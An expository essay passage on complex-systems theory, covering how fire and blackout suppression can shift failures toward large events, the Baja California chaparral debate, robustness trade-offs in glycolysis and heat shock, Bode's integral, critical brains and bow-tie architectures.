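*Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (Newman, Carreras, Lynch and Dobson, 2011) compares blackout prevention with firefighting in a forest model. In the model, firefighters who put out small fires leave more trees standing, and the denser forest then has more large fires.

The increase in large fires depends on how much area the small fires used to burn. In a steady state, everything that grows eventually burns, so larger fires burn whatever the small ones no longer do. If fire sizes follow a power law with $\alpha < 1$ up to some maximum size, fires smaller than a fraction $x$ of that maximum account for about $x^{1-\alpha}$ of the burned area. The table applies this formula to crews who put out every fire smaller than a hundredth of the maximum size.

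| $\alpha$ | Share of burned area in the small fires | Increase in area burned by larger fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 66% |

With the heaviest tails, small fires hardly matter because they burn so little forest. These figures are upper limits, since growth slows a little as the forest fills up. They also refer to the size each fire would have reached if nobody had fought it, which fire records don't show. A fire that crews stop at one hectare might otherwise have burned a thousand.

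In simulations of a power grid, Dobson and colleagues changed the OPA model so that overloaded lines could not fail while fewer than 30 were overloaded. This represents operators who are good at resolving minor overloads. Small blackouts became rarer, but as the grid readjusted over the following years, large blackouts became more frequent in absolute terms. Newman, Carreras and their colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which mitigation makes blackouts of all sizes rarer but the grid settles near its critical point again, with the same ratio of large blackouts to small ones.

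OPA's upgrade rule explains why the first measure backfires. The model upgrades lines that take part in a blackout, but not lines whose overloads the operators resolve. As demand grows and puts more stress on the lines, they still have to take part in blackouts often enough for their limits to keep up. If small blackouts led to half of the upgrades and then stop, large ones have to lead to twice as many. A utility that reinforced its lines after every resolved overload would not need large blackouts to prompt those upgrades. It would be worth running OPA with that rule, because the result may depend heavily on it.

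Prescribed burning, in which crews set fires in mild weather, is meant to break the same link in forests. *Sand and fire* (2021) uses a sandpile model and historical data, and concludes that prescribed burning generally reduces the risk of destructive fires. It also cites an analysis by Yoder and colleagues, in which small early-season fires that were left to burn out made a region more resistant to fire. The sandpile model is weak evidence because it assumes that fuel builds up like sand until it slides, so it cannot be used to test whether fuel build-up controls large fires.

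### Suppression as a filter

Large fires can come to dominate the record even if fuel does not accumulate. Crews can put out most low-intensity fires but hardly any of the most intense ones, so the fires that escape are mostly severe. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this the suppression bias in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*.

They simulated batches of 1,000 ignitions, each with its own weather, and ran the same fires under five policies. One policy was no suppression. Three were "regressive" policies of increasing strength, which suppress mild fires more heavily than intense ones, as most agencies do. The last was a "progressive" policy that does the reverse, within the limits of what crews can put out.

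Under the strongest regressive policy, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% under no suppression. On average, the proportion of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled. Average severity increased as much as it would have over 102 years of climate change in the model. The progressive policy reduced the high-severity proportion by about 15%.

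Suppression did not produce more large fires in the simulation. Each suppressed fire is a cut-down copy of an unsuppressed one, and no fire affects the fuel for later ones, so suppression can only reduce the area burned. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge this reduction in total area, and they point out that leaving out fuel accumulation probably makes their estimate of the harm conservative. The contrast between 91% and 4% is also partly due to the simulated landscape, which has continuous fuel and no firebreaks. Unsuppressed fires there stop only when the weather stops them, which probably makes their sizes more equal than in a real forest. The 91% is more realistic, since the largest 1% of fires in the United States account for 98% of the burned area.

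As the simulated climate dried, burned area doubled every 14 years under the strongest suppression and every 39 years under none. Over 50 years, those rates multiply the burned area by about 11 and 2.4, respectively. Suppression still reduced the burned area at every point, but someone who saw only the first trend might conclude that it was failing.

The model of burning parcels by Hulsey and colleagues shows the filter at work in a simpler setting. Suppose that 96% of fires start in calm weather, when each burning parcel ignites one other on average ($\beta = 1$), and 4% start in a lasting wind, when it ignites two ($\beta = 2$). It follows from the model's rates that a fire starting with one parcel in the wind escapes for good with probability

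$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)^{1+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the firefighting effort.

| | No firefighting | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of burning 1,000 parcels, calm start | 1 in 56 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Chance of burning 1,000 parcels, windy start | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| Chance over all fires | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Share of these large fires that start in wind | 54% | 99.7% |

Firefighting makes large fires about seven times rarer, and wind drives nearly all of those that remain. If every fire started in the same weather, firefighting could not change the share of large fires that are wind-driven.

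Field data support the idea that suppression acts as a filter. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold during extreme burning*, a 2026 study of the southern Rocky Mountains, finds that suppression generally worked in milder conditions, while extreme fire growth was associated with a sixfold increase in failed fire lines. Coop, Balik and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster, bigger, more severe* that a few fast-spreading events burn a disproportionate area in western and boreal North America.

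The filter may also start the fourth mechanism. Kreider and colleagues argue that when crews put out the mild fires, most people encounter only extreme ones, so they see less value in mild fire and are less willing to support managers who would let some of it burn. This is plausible, but they propose it in discussing their results, and their simulation didn't test it because it doesn't include people.

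### The dispute over Baja California

The best-known field test of fuel accumulation compares the two sides of the border between California and Mexico, where similar chaparral, a dense and flammable shrubland, grows. *Suppression fire behavior and fire magnitudes in Californian chaparral* calls the border a natural experiment. Rangers in southern California began to fight fires in 1900, whereas Mexico had no policy of fighting them until the 1960s and did not do so effectively afterwards.

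The geographer Richard Minnich compared satellite images of fires from 1972 to 1980 and found many small fires in Baja California and a few very large ones in southern California. He concluded that frequent small fires had divided the Mexican chaparral into small patches of different ages, and that the young patches had little fuel and stopped fires from spreading. By his account, any given piece of chaparral burns about once every 70 years on either side of the border, so suppression had changed the size of the fires but not the total area burned. This is consistent with the balance between growth and burning in the SOC forest.

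*Historic Fire Regime in Southern California Shrublands* (Keeley and Fotheringham, 2001) identified a serious flaw in Minnich's comparison of Californian and Mexican fires. Minnich's map included two huge Californian fires, from 1932 and 1970, that fell outside the period of the satellite images. The data on them came from US Forest Service records, which had no Mexican equivalent. Without those two fires, the difference between the two sides of the border is much less striking.

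Suppression is not the only thing that changes at the border, either. Keeley and Fotheringham list several other differences:

- People in Baja California start up to five times as many fires, partly to clear brush for grazing.
- The hot, dry Santa Ana winds behind California's largest fires weaken towards the south.
- Southern California can get twice as much rain at similar elevations, so its fuel probably grows faster.
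- Baja California has about a third less chaparral, much of it on a plateau, and few if any continuous stretches as large as the biggest Californian fires.

Any of these could make Mexican fires smaller. On ignitions, Minnich replied that lightning alone would start enough fires to maintain the mosaic, but Keeley and Fotheringham note that he gave no figures for how many strikes start fires.

The historical record is a bigger problem for the fuel explanation. A survey of the San Jacinto forest reserve in the 1890s reported that small scattered fires had burned roughly 6,000 hectares in eight to ten years. Minnich's supporters often cite the survey as a description of the mosaic. But Keeley and Fotheringham point out that the reserve had about 215,000 hectares of brush, so less than 3% of it had burned in a decade. At that rate, more than 90% of the brush would have been over 30 years old,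 with plenty of fuel for a large fire.

Large fires occurred in California before active suppression began. In 1906, a fire burned 60,700 hectares in the same area of Los Padres National Forest where the lightning-caused Marble Cone fire burned 72,400 hectares in 1977. Some people blamed the 1977 fire on half a century of suppression. Keeley and Zedler (2009), in *Large, high-intensity fire events in southern California shrublands*, collected more than 100 newspaper reports of nineteenth-century fires, many of them clearly intense. They found no significant change over 130 years in how often fires exceeded 10,000 hectares. Four of the eight fires of at least 50,000 hectares occurred in the last five years of their record, but those four burned through vegetation of many ages, and Keeley and Zedler suggest drought as the cause.

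They also tested the mosaic in a simulation built on Minnich's main premise, that young vegetation cannot burn. Each cell of a grid became flammable only after a minimum number of years. A mosaic of patches of different ages persisted only if something other than young vegetation severely limited fire size and lightning struck often enough to ignite whatever could burn. Otherwise the patches merged until most of the grid burned in a single year.

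How much the age of the vegetation matters is something one can measure directly. Let $h(t)$ be the yearly chance that vegetation burns when it is $t$ years old. A common form for it is

$$h(t) = \frac{c\,t^{\,c-1}}{b^{\,c}}$$

where $b$ sets the typical interval between fires and $c$ measures the effect of age. If $c = 1$, age makes no difference. Fire histories from ten areas of shrubland between Monterey County and Baja California give values of $c$ from about 0.8 to 2.1 in nine of them. In those nine, the average chance of burning rises from 2.4% a year at age 20 to 4.9% at age 60. That is a real increase, but a 20-year-old stand that burns half as readily as an old one is a poor firebreak.

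The tenth area, near Santa Barbara, has a $c$ of 3.3, and its yearly chance rises from about 1.7% to 22%. Mountains seem to shelter this area from the Santa Ana winds. This suggests that fuel age controls fires where extreme wind does not override it, but one area is weak evidence, and its well-equipped fire service could also contribute to the result. Moritz, who has also defended HOT as an explanation of these fires, reached a similar view of chaparral elsewhere in the region. CFSC (2011), a research brief for fire managers, summarizes his finding that smaller fires became more numerous and smaller after 1950. It also states that shrubland fires typically burn through all age classes.

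Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno (2009), in *A probabilistic view of chaparral and forest fire regimes in southern California*, still describe the Mexican mosaic as resistant to extensive fires and urge the authorities there to preserve it. Both sides may be partly right about different fires. According to *Evidence of increasing wildfire damage with decreasing property price in Southern California*, wind-driven and slower fires burn about equal areas in the region. The slower fires are typically sensitive to the age of forest fuels, but the wind-driven ones do most of the damage to property, so Keeley has the better case for the disasters that people most want to prevent.

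He attributes the growing losses to the spread of cities into the brush. Wildfires destroyed 3,802 structures in California in the 60 years before 1980 and more than twice as many in the next 14. If good fire protection encouraged people to build there, the losses would be an example of the second mechanism, in which people use up the margin. Keeley and Fotheringham attribute the building to population growth and urban expansion, but their figures can't be used to distinguish that explanation from the effect of fire protection.

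### Where fuel does accumulate

The fuel mechanism fits dry pine forests better. Before 1900, frequent fires burned along the ground and kept these forests open. Keeley and his colleagues accept that suppression has changed them.

Even so, the largest fires have not become more frequent everywhere. Guiterman, Margolis and colleagues (2026), in *Size of modern megafire not unprecedented and a cumulative fire deficit persists*, used fire scars in tree rings to reconstruct 375 years of burning in part of Arizona. The 2011 Wallow Fire, the largest in the state's records, burned 217,741 hectares, but about as much of the same landscape burned in 1748, 1847 and 1851. Before 1900, fires of more than 100,000 hectares occurred about every 20 years. The Wallow Fire is the only one of more than 10,000 hectares there since 1970, and the average area burned per year has fallen by 85%.

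So one fire now dominates the total in this landscape, although large fires as a group have become rarer. The fall in burned area is better evidence of this decline than the count of the very largest fires. At the old rate, the expected number of fires above 100,000 hectares in 55 years would be between two and three, but there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing one or none. Size is also a poor guide to harm here, since many of the old fires were large but mild. Guiterman and colleagues expect future fires to be larger still, and probably more severe, as fuel builds up and the climate warms.

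Whether suppression makes fires more severe is harder to determine. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution* (2026) calculates that severe fire has burned 16.9% of California's sequoia groves since 1910. At that rate, severe fire would take 680 years to burn an area equal to all the groves. Estimates for the period before suppression range from 232 to 473 years, so severe fire was more frequent then. But an average over 115 years could hide a recent rise, which would be expected if fuel takes decades to accumulate.

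News From The States reports a study which found that fires larger than 1,000 acres increased by 3% across the western United States, while fires larger than 125,000 acres increased by 136%. Fuel accumulation would produce that pattern, but so would a warmer, drier climate, which the study cites along with human influences.

Suppression can also work as intended. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that, in a simulation of Catalonia, strong, active suppression cut the burned area by up to 89% and reduced the share of it burned by large fires. The simulated crews may be more effective than real ones in extreme weather, but the result shows that suppression does not inevitably increase that share. *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity*, a 2025 review, describes the overall effect of suppression as undetermined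 because long-term monitoring is rare.

### What a manager would have to measure

Testing the effect of suppression by counting large failures takes too long. If a large failure normally happens once every 20 years and suppression doubles the rate, it takes about 180 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Tree rings can provide a fire record that long, but power grid operators have only a few decades of records, and they have rebuilt much of the grid during that time.

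A manager can learn more by checking each step of the mechanism. Suppressing small failures should let stress build up and make large failures more likely if small failures used to relieve much of the stress, large failures depend on it, and nothing else relieves it. A forest manager can map the age of the vegetation that burns, separately for calm and windy days. If old stands burn much more readily than young ones even in high wind, putting out small fires makes large ones more likely. If the wind carries fire through stands of every age, suppression does not have this effect, and the money is better spent on buildings and evacuation routes.

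On a grid, the equivalent is to log the overloads that operators resolve and track the margins on those lines in later years. Shrinking margins would mean that demand is using up the safety gained. The manager would also need to know whether demand grew on its own or operators raised the load because blackouts had become rare, since the utility can reverse only the second.

Evidence of the HOT mechanism appears in the budget. If the money for preventing small failures was taken from inspections, spare equipment or drills for rare emergencies, large failures could become worse at once, even with no change in fuel or load. The mechanism does not apply if the money was new.

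Suppressed failures need to be recorded, along with the weather or load at the time and how fast each failure was spreading when someone stopped it. Without these records, a manager who sees only severe failures cannot tell whether the system has become more dangerous or the crews have just stopped all the others.

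## Living systems and the trade-off between robustness and efficiency

Natural selection can do some of the optimizing that HOT assigns to a planner, so biology should supply some of the theory's best examples. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, point out that a cell needs only a few hundred genes to live in ideal laboratory conditions, while free-living bacteria often have thousands. Most of the extra genes code for sensors and regulators that keep the cell working when conditions change. This regulation uses energy and material, and it can introduce failures of its own.

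### Glycolysis

Cells break down glucose through a pathway called glycolysis to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their other reactions. ATP is one of the few shared components at the centre of metabolism, which biologists compare to the knot of a bow tie. For each molecule of glucose, glycolysis must use two molecules of ATP in its early steps before it makes four in the later ones.

In some experiments, the chemicals in this pathway rise and fall rhythmically, and biologists have looked for the purpose of these oscillations since the 1960s. Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, argue that they have none and are a side effect of keeping the ATP supply steady at low cost. Their model has two variables, the level of ATP, $y$, and the level of the intermediate chemicals, $x$:

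$$\dot{x} = \frac{2y^a}{1+y^{2h}} - \frac{2kx}{1+y^{2g}}$$

$$\dot{y} = -q\,\frac{2y^a}{1+y^{2h}} + (q+1)\,\frac{2kx}{1+y^{2g}} - (1+\delta)$$

The first fraction is the rate of an early enzyme, PFK, which uses ATP to make intermediates. The second is the rate of a later enzyme, PK, which turns intermediates into ATP. The last term is the cell's demand for ATP, and $\delta$ is a change in that demand. ATP inhibits both enzymes, with strengths $h$ and $g$. The speed of the later reactions, $k$, rises with the amount of enzyme. In glycolysis, $q$, the ATP used at the start, and $a$, the degree to which ATP speeds up PFK, are both about 1.

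If demand rises by a small fraction $\delta$, the ATP level eventually settles lower by $\delta/(h-a)$. Stronger feedback on PFK therefore keeps the supply steadier, but the steady state is stable only if

$$0 < h-a < \frac{k+g(1+q)}{q}$$

The feedback has a minimum strength because ATP speeds up the reaction that leads to more ATP, so without enough feedback the ATP level runs away. It also has a maximum strength because the pathway uses ATP before it produces any. When ATP runs short, the feedback speeds up PFK, which uses even more ATP, and new ATP comes only after the later reactions have processed the intermediates. Feedback that is too strong therefore deepens the shortage first and then makes ATP overshoot.

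The table works out an example with $a = q = 1$ and $k = 3$.

| Feedback $h$ | Fall in ATP when demand rises 10% | PFK feedback only ($g = 0$) | Feedback on PK too ($g = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | Stable | Stable |
| 3 | 5% | Stable | Stable |
| 4 | 3.3% | On the verge of oscillating | Stable |
| 6 | 2% | Oscillates | On the verge of oscillating |

A cell can do better than this, but raising $k$ takes more enzyme or more efficient enzyme, and raising $h$ or $g$ takes more complex enzymes. The second feedback loop also makes the system stable for every value of $k$ if $h - 1$ is less than $2g$, so random variation in the amount of enzyme can't start an oscillation. Chandra and colleagues say that most estimates of the real feedback strengths meet this condition.

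They also tried to make yeast oscillate. They grew cells in ethanol, which lowered the concentrations of enzymes in the intermediate reactions, starved them briefly, then switched them to glucose without oxygen. Some of these cells fluctuated before settling, with a period close to the 36 seconds known from dense cell suspensions. Cells grown in glucose did not. No single cell kept oscillating under any treatment, and other researchers had seen sustained oscillations only in dense suspensions and cell-free extracts. These results fit the model's prediction that low enzyme levels bring the system closer to oscillation. They don't show that yeast has the best compromise between steadiness and efficiency, which would require measuring both for alternative designs.

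### Heat shock

Heat makes proteins lose their shape, and a cell dies if too many of them do. The bacterium *E. coli* responds with heat-shock proteins, some of which (the chaperones) refold damaged proteins while others break them down. *Surviving heat shock*, by El-Samad, Kurata and colleagues, reports that heat-shock proteins make up about 2% of the cell's protein at 30°C and 20–25% at 46°C. Maintaining the higher level in mild conditions would be wasteful.

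The cell controls their production through a protein called σ32, which switches on the heat-shock genes. Three mechanisms regulate σ32:

- Heat melts a fold in the RNA that codes for σ32, so the cell makes more of it at once.
- Idle chaperones bind σ32 and keep it inactive. When damaged proteins occupy the chaperones, they release it.
- An enzyme called FtsH destroys σ32 within minutes in normal growth, but much more slowly just after the temperature rises.

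The first mechanism is enough to refold the proteins eventually. But without feedback, a 10% error in the rate of chaperone production changes the number of chaperones by 10%, and the response is slow. *Module-Based Analysis of Robustness Tradeoffs in the Heat Shock Response System* (Kurata, El-Samad and colleagues, 2006) reports a response time of about 80 minutes in simulations. Feedback through the chaperones makes the system much less sensitive to such errors. Regulated destruction by FtsH speeds up the response and reduces random variation. In El-Samad and colleagues' simulations, the number of chaperones averaged about 8,950, with a standard deviation of about 1,500 with regulated destruction and 2,700 without it.

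The drawback is that the cell must constantly make and destroy σ32, and its dependence on FtsH becomes a new weak point. When Kurata and colleagues removed FtsH from their model, σ32 rose explosively, and only the chaperone feedback prevented a dangerous excess of heat-shock proteins. In real bacteria without FtsH, σ32 has a half-life of 40–60 minutes instead of about one minute.

This is a clear case of protection that creates a specific weakness, but it is weaker evidence for optimization, because almost any machine fails when it loses a working part. A related bacterium, *Proteus mirabilis*, keeps more σ32 in stock instead of regulating its destruction, and Kurata and colleagues conclude that evolution may have arrived at one of many workable designs. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, looked for the same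 pattern in three models of the cell cycle and found that fragile mechanisms in them are targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials. This approach is useful for finding drug targets, but it is a weaker test of HOT, because most networks are more sensitive to some parts than to others, whether or not anything optimized them.

### Bode's integral

The glycolysis model is an example of a general limit on feedback, which the engineer Hendrik Bode discovered. Let $|S(\omega)|$ be the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance that oscillates at frequency $\omega$. Below 1, the feedback damps the disturbance, and above 1 it amplifies it. For a suitable loop,

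$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

where the $p_i$ are the unstable poles, whose real parts are the rates at which deviations would grow without feedback. If the system is stable without feedback, there are none and the integral is zero. Damping at some frequencies must then come with amplification at others. Engineers compare this to a waterbed, which rises in one place when someone pushes it down in another.

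A controller that halves all disturbances between 0 and 10 radians per second has to amplify disturbances at other frequencies. It doubles them if it can use only the frequencies from 10 to 20, but makes them only 7% larger if it can spread the amplification evenly from 10 to 110. The amplification is therefore greatest when the usable range of frequencies is narrow.

The formula requires that the system be linear, that its properties stay constant over time, that it have one measured output and one control input, and that the feedback make it stable. The loop's response must also fall off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. Frazzoli (2011) shows in *Lecture 16* that if it falls only as $\kappa/\omega$, the right-hand side gains a term $-\kappa\pi/2$, so for positive $\kappa$ the feedback can damp more than it amplifies. Engineers have extended the formula to delays and multiple loops.

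Systems that are unstable without feedback have more amplification to place. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, gained efficiency from a layout that would make it pitch out of control without a computer. Its engineers argued for years about why the control system could not meet the usual safety margins. The control engineer Gunter Stein later showed with Bode's integral that the aircraft was close to the limit. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, reviews his formula for the peak amplification:

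$$M = \exp\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the unstable growth rate, $\Omega_1$ is the frequency up to which control must work well, and $\Omega_a$ is the highest usable frequency. With Stein's values of 6, 3 and 40 radians per second, $M$ is 1.73, compared with 1.08 for a stable aircraft with the same requirements. Grauer doubts the value of 40, because the aircraft's structure starts to vibrate only at about 70. Using 70 instead would lower $M$ to 1.37, still well above the stable case.

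Glycolysis is worse off than the simple formula suggests. Chandra and colleagues prove a stricter version for pathways that spend their own product, in which most of the amplification has to occur below the frequency $z = k/q$. Whatever the feedback on PFK, and however complex, the peak is at least

$$\max_\omega |S(\omega)| \ge \left|\frac{z+p}{z-p}\right|$$

With $a = q = 1$ and no feedback on PK, the lower bound on peak amplification is 1.55 for $k = 3$ and 2.41 for $k = 1$. A cell that uses less enzyme, and so has a lower $k$, must therefore have stronger amplification at some frequency. Feedback on PK lowers the two bounds to 1.37 and 1.62.

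### A conservation law and a budget

Writers often merge this limit with HOT. For example, Scientific Computing World presents HOT together with the idea, from Csete and Doyle's *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (2002), that robustness may be a conserved quantity. Both arguments imply that systems will be robust in some respects and fragile in others, but for different reasons.

The PLR model has no conserved quantity. A better allocation lowers the average loss, and a larger budget lowers every loss. Bode's integral, by contrast, has the same value for a good controller and a bad one, and it doesn't depend on how often disturbances occur. It also doesn't explain heavy tails, because in a linear system doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, so small causes don't set off cascades with enormous effects.

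The two arguments can be combined. A designer who knows which frequencies of disturbance are rare can place the unavoidable amplification at those frequencies, which would be a HOT allocation under Bode's constraint. But one would have to show that a cell does this, and the glycolysis model can't be used to show it because it contains no distribution of disturbances.

The ageing immune system is closer to the original HOT argument because the budget, categories and probabilities all have clear biological counterparts. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models a limited population of immune cells that must cover all possible infections. As a person ages, memory cells tuned to past infections replace naive cells that could respond to new ones. Protection against common infections improves while protection against rare ones gets worse, even if no cell deteriorates.

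### Forests that evolve

Zhou and colleagues tested whether mutation and selection can produce HOT designs without a planner. Their organisms are forests on a 16 by 16 grid, and a mutation plants or removes one tree. Sparks become rarer with distance from one corner, and by the paper's formula the opposite quarter of the grid receives about one spark in 445. Each generation, every forest has two offspring, and up to 1,000 survive. Any forest with a yield below 0.4 dies.

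The population has two types. "Tortoises" are selected for their average yield over all possible sparks, and "hares" for their yield after a single spark. Each type has 50 protected places, so neither can disappear.

Both types evolved compact cells with firebreaks, at densities far above the critical point. The tortoises kept a firebreak near the safe corner, but the hares lost theirs because it took up space and almost never helped. The hares had higher yields most of the time and filled nearly all the unprotected places, until a spark hit the safe corner and cut them back to their 50 protected places. The tortoises then multiplied, but the hares soon overtook them and the cycle repeated. Without protected places, one type took over within about ten generations, largely by luck, and if it was the hares, they eventually died out.

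The tortoises are unrealistic, because no real organism competes on its average performance over every possible disaster, but Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced them with hares that mutate slowly. A bigger problem is that every hare faces the same spark in each generation. The hares are nearly identical by the time a rare spark strikes, so it kills almost all of them at once. If sparks struck each forest separately, rare ones would presumably kill a few hares at a time and there might be no crash. The model is therefore better suited to droughts or changes in climate, which affect a whole species, than to accidents that affect individuals.

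### Extinctions as avalanches

SOC offers a different account of extinction. In a model that Per Bak and Kim Sneppen published in 1993, species are arranged in a ring, each with a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step, the least fit species and its two neighbours get new random values, because a change in one species alters the conditions for those that depend on it. Eventually, nearly all the values are above about 0.67. Long quiet periods then alternate with avalanches in which species are replaced. These avalanches come in all sizes, and even a large one can occur without an outside shock.

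Self-organized criticality (SOC) explains how one extinction could lead to many, which a list of meteorite impacts does not. But Zhou and colleagues object that species in SOC models are single numbers, with no structure for selection to act on. The models' power laws are also much shallower than the fossil record's (the ring model has an $\alpha$ of only about 0.07). In a large system, critical avalanches affect a negligible share of species, while real mass extinctions removed a large share. They add that palaeontologists have largely rejected SOC because they attribute the largest extinctions to outside causes. Zhou and colleagues advocate the rival theory, highly optimized tolerance, but the mismatch in exponents does count against the simple model.

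An outside trigger doesn't fully explain the damage, which also depends on what the trigger hits. Zhou and colleagues suggest that impacts were so destructive because they had become rare, which allowed vulnerable specialists to evolve on the surface. Microbes deep underground would hardly have been affected. This is speculative, but it is a true HOT explanation, in which the rarity of the disturbance causes the fragility.

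### Brains near a critical point

The critical view has stronger support in the brain. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of activity in slices and cultures of rat cortex. The sizes of these "neuronal avalanches" followed a power law with an $\alpha$ of about 1/2, and each active electrode was followed by about one more. Both values match those of a critical branching process. According to the critical-brain hypothesis, brains stay near this point because it helps them process information. If the branching ratio is too low, weak signals die out, and if it is too high, every signal sets off the whole network. In 2009, Woodrow Shew, Plenz and colleagues used drugs to shift the balance of excitation and inhibition in cultured cortex. They found that the tissue could distinguish the widest range of stimulus strengths when its avalanches looked critical.

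The power law alone is weak evidence of criticality. Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed that units that don't influence one another can produce similar avalanche statistics if they share a fluctuating input. Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann estimated the branching ratio in living animals with a method that accounts for the many neurons experimenters can't record, and typically found about 0.98. At that ratio, avalanches would look critical up to a few thousand events. A ratio slightly below 1 would also leave a margin of safety against runaway activity, such as a seizure, but would make the network somewhat less sensitive.

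Keith Hengen and Shew defended the hypothesis in a 2025 review of 140 published data sets. They attribute much of the long disagreement to a choice of method unrelated to the underlying activity. Their explanation answers the complaint that the measured exponents are inconsistent, but it doesn't remove the problem of shared input. To address that problem, experimenters have to intervene in the tissue, as Shew and colleagues did with drugs.

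### When optimization leads to a critical point

If brains sit near a critical point because they work best there, optimization and criticality are compatible explanations. Chen and Prokopenko make a general argument of this kind. They define thermodynamic efficiency as the order a system gains from a small change in a control parameter, such as temperature, divided by the work needed to make the change. In the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours, this ratio becomes infinite at the critical point. They propose that groups such as flocks and swarms organize themselves to reach the state where this efficiency is highest.

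The calculation shows where a further step towards order takes the least effort, which isn't necessarily where a system should stop. A system that benefits from order would keep going past the critical point as long as the benefit of each step outweighed the effort. Explaining why a system stays at the critical point requires a separate benefit that peaks there, such as sensitivity to weak signals or to an approaching predator.

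As Carlson and Doyle suggested, optimization can lead to criticality when it controls only a coarse setting, such as the density of trees, and to HOT when it can arrange the parts, as in the evolved forests.

Brains regulate their overall excitability and also strengthen or weaken individual connections. One could test which matters more for large avalanches by shuffling the connections in a detailed model of a circuit while keeping the branching ratio the same. If the avalanche sizes hardly changed, overall excitability would explain them. If large avalanches became much more common, the original arrangement of connections must have been suppressing them.

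## Bow-tie and hourglass architectures

A bow tie connects many inputs to many outputs through a few shared components. Engineers usually draw the shape upright and call it an hourglass. The narrow core, also called the knot or waist, makes a system easy to extend, but a failure there can affect everything else. *Bow ties, metabolism and disease* (Csete and Doyle, 2004) describes the bow tie as a way to balance efficiency, robustness and the ability to evolve, and says its fragilities are predictable enough to help explain disease.

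Metabolism is the standard biological example of a bow-tie architecture. Tanaka, Csete and Doyle (2005) explain in *Highly optimised global organisation of metabolic networks* that bacteria break down many kinds of nutrients into just 12 precursors, such as pyruvate. They also charge up a few carriers, such as ATP, which transfers energy, and NADH, which transfers hydrogen and electrons. The cell then builds its amino acids, nucleotides and fats from the precursors, with the carriers' help. A typical reaction involves four substances, two of them carriers.

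On the Internet, the core is the Internet Protocol (IP), which labels packets of data with addresses so that the network can forward them. Browsers and email programs sit above it, and cables, optical fibres and radio links lie below. Akhshabi and Dovrolis (2011), in *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture*, point out that several other protocols competed with IPv4, the dominant version of IP, until the early 1990s.

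### What a narrow core saves

Connecting each of $n$ kinds of application directly to each of $m$ kinds of link would take $n \times m$ interfaces. One shared protocol reduces this to $n + m$. For 50 kinds of application and 20 kinds of link, that is 70 interfaces instead of 1,000.

The core has to stay narrow for this to work. If every application and every link had to support each of $k$ core protocols, the number of interfaces would be $k(n+m)$. In the example, 14 core protocols would need 980 interfaces, and 15 would need 1,050, which is more than the design with no core needs.

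A core also lets each side change independently. A new kind of link needs only one interface to IP before all 50 applications can use it. Engineers could replace copper with fibre without rewriting email programs. Similarly, a bacterium that acquires an enzyme for turning a new sugar into an existing precursor can immediately use that sugar to build everything it makes from the precursor. Tanaka and colleagues argue that if every combination of nutrient and product had its own pathway, bacteria would need a vastly larger genome, vastly more complex enzymes, or both.

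Designers also have to decide how much the core should do. Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, treats this as a question of logic. A specification is a list of properties that the shared layer guarantees, and $S_1$ is weaker than $S_2$ if everything in $S_1$ follows from $S_2$. Let $\text{post}(S)$ be the set of applications that programmers could build on a specification, and $\text{pre}(S)$ the set of technologies that could implement it. If $S_1$ is weaker than $S_2$, then

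$$\text{post}(S_1) \subseteq \text{post}(S_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{pre}(S_1) \supseteq \text{pre}(S_2)$$

An application that needs only the guarantees in $S_1$ will also run on $S_2$, and a technology that delivers $S_2$ also delivers $S_1$. Weakening the core therefore allows more implementations but fewer applications. IP, for example, does not guarantee that packets arrive, or that they arrive in order, so almost any link can support it. Programs that need reliable delivery add another protocol, TCP, which resends lost packets.

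Beck advises listing the applications that the system must support, then choosing the weakest specification that supports them all. The theorem doesn't determine which applications belong on the list, and Beck calls that choice the most consequential one. The trade-off is not always strict. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) notes that changing the strength of the core sometimes leaves the set of applications or the set of implementations unchanged.

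### What a shared core exposes

A parasite that can use the core gains access to everything behind it. A virus carries genes but not the machinery to read them. Since nearly all organisms share the same genetic code, a cell reads viral genes as readily as its own.

Biologists have tested how much viruses depend on the standard genetic code by changing it. In 2021, Jason Chin's group in Cambridge engineered *E. coli* to do without three of the code's 64 codons, the three-letter words in which genes are written, and removed the molecules that read those three. The bacteria could still make their own proteins, but the viruses the group tested could not reproduce in them because viral genes still used the missing codons.

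In 2023, Akos Nyerges, George Church and colleagues reported viruses that overcame this defence by carrying their own molecules for reading the codons. The group then gave two of the codons a new meaning, which introduced errors into the viral proteins and stopped every virus they tested. The change also removed one benefit of a shared code, the ability to receive working genes from other organisms.

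Faults in the core can be as damaging as parasites. Tanaka and colleagues note that metabolism tolerates large swings in nutrients and products, but fairly small fluctuations in ATP are lethal. Cells reduce this danger by regulating ATP tightly, for example through feedback on glycolysis.

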